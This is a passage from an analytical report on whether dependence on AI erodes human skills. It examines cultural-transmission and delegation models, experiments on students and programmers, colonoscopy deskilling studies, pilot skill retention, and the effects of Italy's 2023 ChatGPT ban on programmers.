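Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − γ. The smallest population that can keep the skill is therefore:

N* = e^(α/β − γ)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. If it is 8, the threshold N* is e^7.423, or about 1,670 people. With fewer learners than that, the best of them usually fails to match the previous best, and average skill falls in every generation. The threshold is very sensitive to α/β.

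| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the required population by about 2.7, so hard skills decline first. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from slow improvement to decline, while one with a ratio of 6 would keep improving, but more slowly.

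### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period.

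To estimate N, Henrich started from about 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact, left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills. That gave 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people, enough to keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8. He concluded that isolation had reduced the number of learners, so hard skills decayed while easy ones survived. But nobody had measured α or β for any of these skills, so the model matches only the general pattern of the losses.

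Dwight Read, another anthropologist, argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their surroundings, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on their numbers. In his original paper, Henrich had tried to rule out the environment as the explanation by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, where people in a similar cold, wet climate used bows, nets and barbed spears. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "skill", which Henrich (2006) replied he had meant to include knowledge.

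Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raised broader objections in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever most people do, population size makes no difference to skill. Henrich had also considered learners who copy a parent some of the time and the best practitioner the rest of the time, and his equation then gives a slower decline with the same threshold. Both results can be correct. The disagreement is about whether people in the past sought out the best practitioner at all, and Vaesen and colleagues found no good evidence that any ancient population did so consistently.

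Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the history. In their reading, the only artefact that the Tasmanians demonstrably gave up was the bone point, which is simple to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make and should have disappeared first if difficulty decided which skills were lost. Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that had compared population size with at least one rival explanation for the complexity of people's tools or culture. Two found a link with population size and six did not.

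Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking pool of learners destroys skills. The equation still follows from its assumptions, and one of them may fit modern professions better than ancient foragers, because trainees do compete to work with well-known experts. A more serious gap is that the equation leaves out practice time. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can make up for a lack of gifted learners by practising more.

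### Small occupations and written records

A small number of specialists is not evidence that a skill is dying. In a modern economy, N in Henrich's equation is the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another, which may be a few hundred in a country of many millions. The equation seems to predict that a skill shared by so few people will decay. But Vaesen and colleagues note that specialisation tends to make a society's techniques more complex, even though fewer people learn each skill, because specialists can spend all their time on one thing.

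The logarithm also reduces the effect of losing recruits. Suppose an occupation with an α/β of 8 has 2,000 learners, and the number falls by 19 per cent, the size of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in exposed jobs. The remaining 1,620 are just below the threshold, and skill goes from rising by 0.18β per generation to falling by 0.03β. An occupation with 20,000 learners would stay well above the threshold after the same cut. The danger is limited to occupations already close to their threshold, and nobody knows which those are.

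Adding records to Henrich's model changes its results more than changing the number of learners does. In the original model, learners copy only living people. A film or manual could instead preserve the best performance anyone has achieved. If learners can copy it as well as they could copy a living expert, then with 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8, average skill still falls by about 0.5β in the first generation. The next generation copies the same record and reaches the same level, so the decline stops.

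Real manuals are worse than that because they leave out tacit knowledge. People who have only the manual would face a larger α than people who also have a teacher, and the fixed loss could be big enough to make the skill useless. But their skill would not decline with each generation, and they could improve it by experiment.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) observed in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that small groups can also lose a complex technology by chance. A low truck factor signals this risk, even where the knowledge is easy to copy. For the specialists behind a critical function, chance loss is probably a more immediate risk than the slow decay in Henrich's equation, whose time step is a generation.

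### Novices who learn beside experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Enrique Ide, 2026) models workplaces where novices pick up tacit knowledge by working with an expert. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a project made up of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks, and n novices do the rest. Each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they worked for. There are as many novices as experts, and n is greater than 1, so only the best 1/n of experts can find enough novices to run a project. The other experts produce nothing and pass on no skills. Each generation therefore learns only from the best experts of the one before, and in the long run output grows by a factor of n^θ per period, where θ is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

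If AI takes over more of the routine tasks, so that each expert needs Δ fewer novices, output rises immediately for two reasons. Machines do the tasks better than novices did, and the novices whom the top experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now run their own projects. But those novices learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves, so the long-run growth factor drops to (n − Δ)^θ. Every novice still has a job, so the problem would not appear in employment figures.

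If a machine is m/h times as productive as a novice, then t periods after the change:

output with the new automation ÷ output without it = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

The first two factors, the immediate gains, are greater than 1 and do not change over time. The third starts at 1 and shrinks in every period, so it eventually outweighs them. In Ide's illustration, n is 1.7, Δ is 0.5, θ is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. Before the change, the top 59 per cent of experts train everyone, and afterwards the top 83 per cent do.

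| Periods after the change | Output relative to no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 3 | just under 1 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

Ide's discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years. On these numbers, automation would look like a success for nearly three decades. Rohde uses the term "capability masking" for cases where managers mistake high output for lasting capability. Here, output would in fact stay high for most of a career.

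If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they would pay the best experts to keep training them. Ide assumes that they can't, because lenders can't seize tacit knowledge as collateral. Novices can then pay only with their cheap labour, which automation makes less valuable. As a result, experts automate more than is good for later generations. Whether society as a whole loses depends on how much weight it gives to the future.

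Several changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If machines save experts enough time to run more projects at once, the top experts may end up with more novices in total. This is unlikely if the machines are barely better than novices, or if supervising the remaining novices still takes most of the expert's day. Automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm learning, and AI that creates new work for novices speeds up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than these more favorable cases, but he acknowledges that no study has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. The best support for his mechanism comes from other settings. For example, economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research years later.

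The main limitation of Ide's model for the failure considered here is that skill can grow more slowly but never falls. The machines also never stop, and novices can still do every automated task by hand. His equations can still be used to estimate roughly how far output would fall if the machines did stop. Each expert would need 2.7 novices, so fewer projects could run and each would produce less. Output would fall by about 76 per cent if the stop came after the new automation, compared with about 60 per cent if it came before. These percentages are illustrative, but it is plausible that the loss would be greater after more automation, and the true loss would be larger than estimated if novices had forgotten the manual tasks or never learned them.

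Ide cites a 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues that treats loss more directly. In it, AI agents replace people's own effort to learn, and the public stock of knowledge gradually shrinks.

### Capability, delegation and a threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who lose a skill because they hand the work to AI. Human capability H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. If a is the speed of learning and b the speed of forgetting, then:

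change in H = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first part, learning, is proportional to 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and to 1 − H because progress slows near mastery. It also depends on H because people build new skill on what they already know. The water utility described earlier is similar, since its existing operators train new ones. The 0.01 lets people with no skill left start learning again, very slowly. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

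Park and colleagues use baseline values of a = 0.05 and b = 0.03. With these values, people at H = 0.8 stay at that level if they delegate about a quarter of their tasks. If they delegate half, they forget three times as fast as they learn.

A second equation describes how delegation, D, changes. D rises when the AI's capability, K, exceeds human skill, H, and it rises faster when other people are delegating too. This creates a feedback loop in which people who lose skill find the AI better by comparison, so they delegate more work and lose even more skill.

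Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, starting with H around 0.8 and D around 0.1. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. They put the threshold for K at about 0.85, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings. The paper's title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

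The threshold is less certain than it looks because it does not follow from the equations alone. Full independence (H = 1, D = 0) remains stable in the equations for every K below 1. When Park and colleagues started them at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, capability stayed near 1 until K reached 1. The lower threshold appears in simulations that add random variation and start people closer to the edge. The results also depend on scope, the share of tasks AI can do, which appears in neither of the two printed equations.

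It is also unclear what a K of 0.85 would mean in practice. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by expert human scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, which they treat as upper bounds. If the GPT-4 figure were accurate, the world would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago, but a model that passes a medical exam cannot necessarily do 86 per cent of a doctor's work.

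A version of the model with two skills tests the common reply that people freed from one task will get better at another. Putting the saved time into the second skill raised total capability slightly as long as AI was good only at the first, but people lost both skills when AI became good at both.

### Regular practice without AI

To simulate time without AI, Park and colleagues set K at 0.9 and made the AI fail at random for a given share of the time. In separate runs, they required people to do a share of their tasks unaided, on top of a background failure rate of 5 per cent.

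| Share of time or tasks without AI | Final H with random failures | Final H with required practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 5% | 0.160 | not run |
| 10% | not run | 0.218 |
| 12% | 0.208 | not run |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 25% | 0.346 | not run |
| 30% | not run | 0.418 |
| 40% | not run | 0.528 |

People whose AI is unavailable a quarter of the time keep 2.7 times as much capability as people whose AI never fails, but they still lose more than half of the roughly 0.8 they started with. Park and colleagues recommend one AI-free day a week as a modest policy. Under these assumptions, that raises H by 92 per cent over the baseline, but only to 0.305, which is still far below the starting level.

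The simulation also leaves out the harm that failures cause, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its AI, or a growing backlog. An organisation that wanted the benefit of failures would do better to schedule practice than to tolerate an unreliable system, and judging by the figures for required practice, it would probably lose nothing by doing so.

Park and colleagues' equation does not support their claim that a society which had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. When AI stops, D falls to zero and only the learning term remains. Solving the equation from H = 0 with a at 0.05 gives about 92 steps to reach H = 0.5. Full delegation takes equally long to bring H down from 0.8 to 0.05. The paper gives about 78 units of time for recovery in one place and about 2,000 in another. The larger figure seems to assume that people keep learning at the very slow initial rate,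 although they speed up as they improve. The model therefore describes a long but repairable loss. The loss would be permanent only if the 0.01 were zero, meaning that nobody could relearn the skill from records, experiments or outsiders.

### What school test scores can support

Park and colleagues tested the learning equation on mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They used 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and took each country's rate of internet use as a proxy for D. With three fitted parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation.

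Much of that variation lies between countries such as Finland and Indonesia, whose scores were already far apart in 2003. An equation that starts from each country's own level will reproduce those gaps easily, and the paper does not state how it sets the starting levels. Two simpler models fitted the scores more closely, at 96.1 and 98.1 per cent, but used 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has the lowest, and therefore best, score on BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters. It scores 521, against 547 and 541. If the 15 starting levels came from the data, counting them as parameters would raise its score to about 590, which is worse than both of the others.

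Even if the model had won a fair comparison, the result would not support claims about experts. Each round of PISA tests a new group of teenagers who are still learning mathematics, so the scores do not measure whether skilled adults forget what they know. People can use the Internet without delegating mathematics to it, and the data end in 2022, before most people had used generative AI. The pandemic, migration and changes in teaching also affect scores. Most importantly, Park and colleagues supplied D from outside the model, so the exercise did not test the feedback between skill and delegation that produces the threshold. They in effect concede this by calling the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis".

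They have even less evidence on experts. They estimated the speed of forgetting from one before-and-after figure for endoscopists and one for pilots, and the right choice of b will fit any single figure exactly. They also treated pilots' 38 per cent failure rate on a task as a 38 per cent loss of skill. These are different measures, because a pilot who narrowly fails has lost much less skill than one who has forgotten everything.

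### Where the models agree and what nobody has measured

In all three models, people's future skill depends on their current skill, so a loss today makes teaching or relearning harder later. The loss also builds up gradually, which leaves time to notice it if someone is measuring skill as well as output. The models differ on the tipping point. In Henrich's model it is a number of learners, and in Park and colleagues' model it is a level of AI capability. In Ide's model, growth only slows as long as each expert still needs more than one novice. The models therefore provide no shared basis for claiming that society is approaching a single threshold of skill loss.

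The missing measurements are fairly ordinary ones, and employers or researchers could collect most of them.

| Unknown quantity | What depends on it | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How far trainees fall short of their teachers, and how much they vary (α and β) | The number of learners that keeps a skill alive | Give teachers and trainees the same practical test |
| How many people in a critical occupation learn from one another (N) | Whether the occupation is near that number | Survey who trained whom, across employers |
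| Where juniors go when top experts stop hiring them | Whether automation slows later growth | Follow junior workers from job to job |
| How fast experts forget and relearn (b and a) | How long a recovery takes after a stop | Test the same people before, during and after AI use |

If AI systems stopped, the speed of relearning would be the most important of these because it directly affects how long restoration takes. Doubling this speed, a in Park and colleagues' equation, would cut the recovery from 92 steps to 46. But a step in their simulation has no fixed length. A critical function with a month of reserves would survive 46 steps if each lasted half a day, but would fail long before the end if each lasted a week.

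## Experiments and clinical studies of skill after AI use

Researchers have begun to collect some of the figures that the models lack, by testing how pupils, programmers and doctors perform without AI after using it.

Someone who does badly without AI after relying on it may have one of three problems. They may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. They may have learned it, but the skill decayed through lack of practice. Or they may still have the skill but need time to readjust, like someone who stalls a manual car on the first morning after years of driving an automatic. These problems look the same on the first day without AI, but readjusting might take a few hours, while learning the skill for the first time might take years.

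| What has happened | Test before using AI | First test without AI | Test after brief practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill was never there | Low | Low | Low |
| The skill has decayed | High | Low | Better, but below the old level |
| The skill is intact but slow to resume | High | Low | Back at the old level |

Telling them apart takes all three tests, and most researchers have run only one or two.

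### Learners who practised with AI

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known school trial in 2025. About 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with their notes and textbooks alone, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that teachers had set up to give hints but not answers. All then sat an exam without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such trials, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam. Pupils with the hint version did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as pupils without AI.

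The 17 per cent gap means that pupils with the plain chatbot learned less from the same lessons than the other group, not that they forgot mathematics they had known. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other changes over the same years may explain part of the pattern.

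*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people more like the specialists who would be needed if AI systems stopped. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

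The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, although it is nearer 15 per cent of the total marks. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). With 26 people in each group, the plausible range is roughly 0.2 to 1.3 by a standard approximation, so the effect could be small or very large. The AI group was also not significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill engineers would need most if they had to repair a system without AI. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent. But participants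 chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious programmers may have learned more with any tool.

In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the comparison group, who were told to work without AI, used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings before running the main trial.

Shen and Tamkin also cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who compare AI to an exoskeleton. They studied consultants with no technical training who could do data science with AI but not after it was removed. The consultants had not lost any skill, because they had never been data scientists. An employer that relied on them would still have no fallback if the AI stopped, but a survey of deskilled staff would not count them.

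### Repeats and exceptions in 2026

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, including 191 people who had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People who had used AI solved fewer of them and skipped more, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

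Most adults learned fractions at school and would not forget them in one sitting. It is more likely that these participants had stopped trying or had not warmed up than that they had lost the skill. The control group had just worked through the earlier problems by hand, so part of its advantage may be ordinary practice. The participants also had little at stake, and an engineer trying to restore a power grid would presumably make more effort.

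*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no clear harm on average from AI help. In the experiment, 111 people played a game with AI help and 100 played without it. Players with help held 27.3 of 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without. Everyone then played later rounds unaided. The players who had used AI showed no reliable advantage in these rounds, but they rated their own success higher than the other players rated theirs. Among 97 players, those who had done better with the AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31).

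*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse after it was gone, and their scores with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. People chose whether to ask for help, so weaker puzzlers may have asked more. Wu and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating each person's initial ability, and found that people who had done more of the reasoning themselves improved more. In both experiments, output with AI was a poor guide to ability without it, which supports Rohde's worry about capability masking.

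Some groups avoid the harm from AI use, and others benefit from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was doing the work improved more slowly, unless they had links to the teams entering two elite contests. The data are observational, and the elite programmers may have used AI differently or had better coaching. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. These people did the task themselves, unlike workers at a firm that hands the task to AI.

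### Experienced doctors in Poland

The participants in these trials were learning a skill or using a simple one. Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

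Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

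The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). If AI caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas in some patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

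There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. The study had no comparison centres without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in that period, counting those with AI, against 795 before. The doctors were therefore busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The records of more than a third of patients didn't give the reason for the examination. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

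The drop also varied by centre and was largest at the two that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations done with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. This is perhaps the most awkward result, because the rate should have risen if AI helps and only unaided skill had declined. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low in the later period both with and without AI, although the shortfall with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because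 using AI had already made doctors in those trials' no-AI groups worse at finding adenomas without it.

Even if AI was responsible, decay is a strange explanation for such a rapid change in people with decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss a general time trend, but it counts equally against decay. They prefer the explanation that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, propose that doctors move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the ability to work without the tool, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Budzyń and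 colleagues reply that their study is a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

### A contrary result in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design needed to answer the question. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

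| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval overlaps with the Polish one, so a modest loss remains possible. Among the individual doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. The less experienced doctors had little practice without AI in the final phase, and some were still improving as they gained experience, which could have hidden a loss.

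Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish study, think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Among the experienced Norwegians, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI. By then, ordinary work could have reversed any loss without retraining. That would be a case of slow resumption, and would suggest a shorter restoration time.

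The size of the growths may also explain why the results differ. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The drop in detection may have been mostly in small growths, which the Norwegian measure ignores. Both results could then be right, and the medical harm would be smaller than the overall drop suggests.

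Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. But doctors may improve enough over three years to hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish drop as a signal from a single before-and-after study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's main studies, makes that caution look more justified.

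### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and graded their flying. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised manual flying.

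The pilots had more trouble with reasoning about the flight. Without the moving map, some lost track of where the aircraft was, chose the wrong next step in the navigation or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these thinking skills only if they stay mentally involved while supervising the automation.

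This distinction matters because repairing a failed system is mostly reasoning. An operator who remembers how to turn a valve still has to work out which valves to turn and in what order. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot after years of flying with automation and had no earlier scores, so they could not separate skills that had decayed from skills that some pilots never had. Airline pilots also have regular simulator checks, which few other occupations require, so they had practised manual control more than their years of automated flying suggest.

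Manual control does not always hold up so well. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, generally flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Budzyń and colleagues cite the study as a parallel to their own result in their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues. However, the study compared pilots whose jobs gave them different amounts of practice, and did not test the same pilots before and after they used automation.

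### How quickly lapsed skills return

No published experiment seems to have measured how long people take to regain a skill after AI has been doing the task for them. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it found no clear loss of skill. Estimates of recovery time therefore have to rely on older research on forgetting.

In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how long he took to relearn lists of meaningless syllables he had memorised. Relearning a list took about a third less time than first learning it when he waited a day, and about a fifth less when he waited a month. People therefore keep something useful even when they can no longer perform a task. Physical skills can last much better. Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a task resembling flying by instruments and tested them up to two years later. The trainees had lost very little skill, and regained it within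 minutes of practice.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and it fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. This fits what Casner and colleagues saw in the cockpit, and suggests that the skills people most need to diagnose a fault are among the quickest to fade.

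Regulators already treat restoring a lapsed skill as very different from training someone new. An American airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must make three under supervision, often in a simulator, before carrying passengers again. A newcomer needs years of training to qualify for the same job. The 90-day rule is based on a judgement about safety rather than a measurement of skill.

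The hypothetical water utility from earlier was 16 operators short, and new recruits took 30 days to train. Suppose 16 former operators come back instead. If their skill has decayed and relearning takes a third less time, they are ready on day 20, which is still too late for a town with 10 days of reserves. If their skill is intact and they need three days to get used to the controls again, the town never runs short. In Park and colleagues' equation, people relearn at the same speed as they first learned, so it would not distinguish these two cases.

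Retraining works only for people who once had the skill. Bainbridge noticed that in automated plants, people who have never done the work by hand eventually replace those who have. The average restoration time could therefore rise a great deal even if no one forgot anything.

### From individuals to whole occupations

The studies of AI use are also shorter than the period over which people worry that skills will decline. Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, and the Polish comparison covered six months. A programmer who learned little about Trio in 35 minutes might have caught up within a week of real work, or the shortfall might grow with every new tool they learned in the same way. Nobody has followed the same professionals long enough to find out.

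Almost all the researchers tested people one at a time, on tasks whose answers or quality they could judge in advance. Engineers restoring a payment system after a stop would instead have to find out what was wrong, divide the work and fit the pieces together. Tests of individuals may exaggerate the danger, because one team member who remembers a procedure can show the others. They may also understate it, because everyone outside the experiment still had working tools. Shen and Tamkin's unaided programmers could search the web, and the Polish doctors worked in hospitals where everything else ran normally.

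The timed repair test suggested earlier for AI-written code would resemble a real stop more closely if whole teams took it. Until someone runs such a test, the closest evidence comes from organisations that actually lost a tool, such as an accounting firm that had to work without the software its staff relied on.

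## Cases in which AI or other automation was taken away

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the model. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. People in Italy lost official access to a popular AI tool for about four weeks, with almost no warning, while neighbouring countries kept it.

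Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the ban's effect on programmers by comparing over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after it. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries. In a hypothetical example, if the share of programmers active on an average day rose from 20 to 21 per cent in Italy and from 20 to 24 per cent in the neighbouring countries, the estimated effect would be −3 percentage points, because Italian activity rose by 3 points less than it probably would have without the ban. The method assumes that activity in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

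The first version of the study reported that, on the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. It found no clear effect over the next three working days. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, went up in Italy, and so did use of Tor, a network that does much the same. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had spent the first two days getting round the ban.

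The 50 per cent figure was uncertain. These programmers each had only about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on a given day. The estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 2.2, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths of the original rate. Three other measures of activity showed no clear effect, and no measure showed a clear effect for programmers without an organisation.

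A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which added Spain to the comparison, increased the sample to over 36,000 users and used broader measures of output. This time they found no significant effect on output overall. The chance that a user did any productive work on a given day was about 23 per cent, and the estimate is precise enough that a relative fall of more than about 4 per cent is unlikely.

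Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to be active on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. The effect shrank over the following days. The ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, and beginners may have lost time on errors they could not spot. It may instead have distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell which, because they had no data on how people used it.

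The 2024 paper also found a result in the opposite direction. Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported fault or request on a project's to-do list), mainly because of a drop among experienced users. This is the work that would matter most after a stop. The economists tested ten outcomes, and after they corrected for testing so many, the results they singled out as still significant were the gains among beginners. The drop is still a hint that some skilled people had already started to use ChatGPT for routine repairs in 2023.

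Italy's experience is weak evidence of what a stop would do today, because programmers depended on ChatGPT much less then. It had been available for four months, and practically everyone in the sample had learned to program without it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Anyone with a VPN could also keep using ChatGPT, at least on a private computer, though many employers prohibited such tools. The economists studied only the first four working days after the ban, because Easter followed. They measured the effect of losing one of several new tools for a few days, whereas an engineer at Anthropic would lose the model that writes most of the company's code.

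Investors took a gloomier view of the ban than the GitHub data support. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, in "Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI" (2023), found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned roughly 9 per cent less during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. That difference is surprisingly large for the temporary loss of one chatbot, and may reflect fear of stricter regulation. In any case, a share price reflects what investors expect rather than what a company's staff can do.

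### Trading during ChatGPT outages

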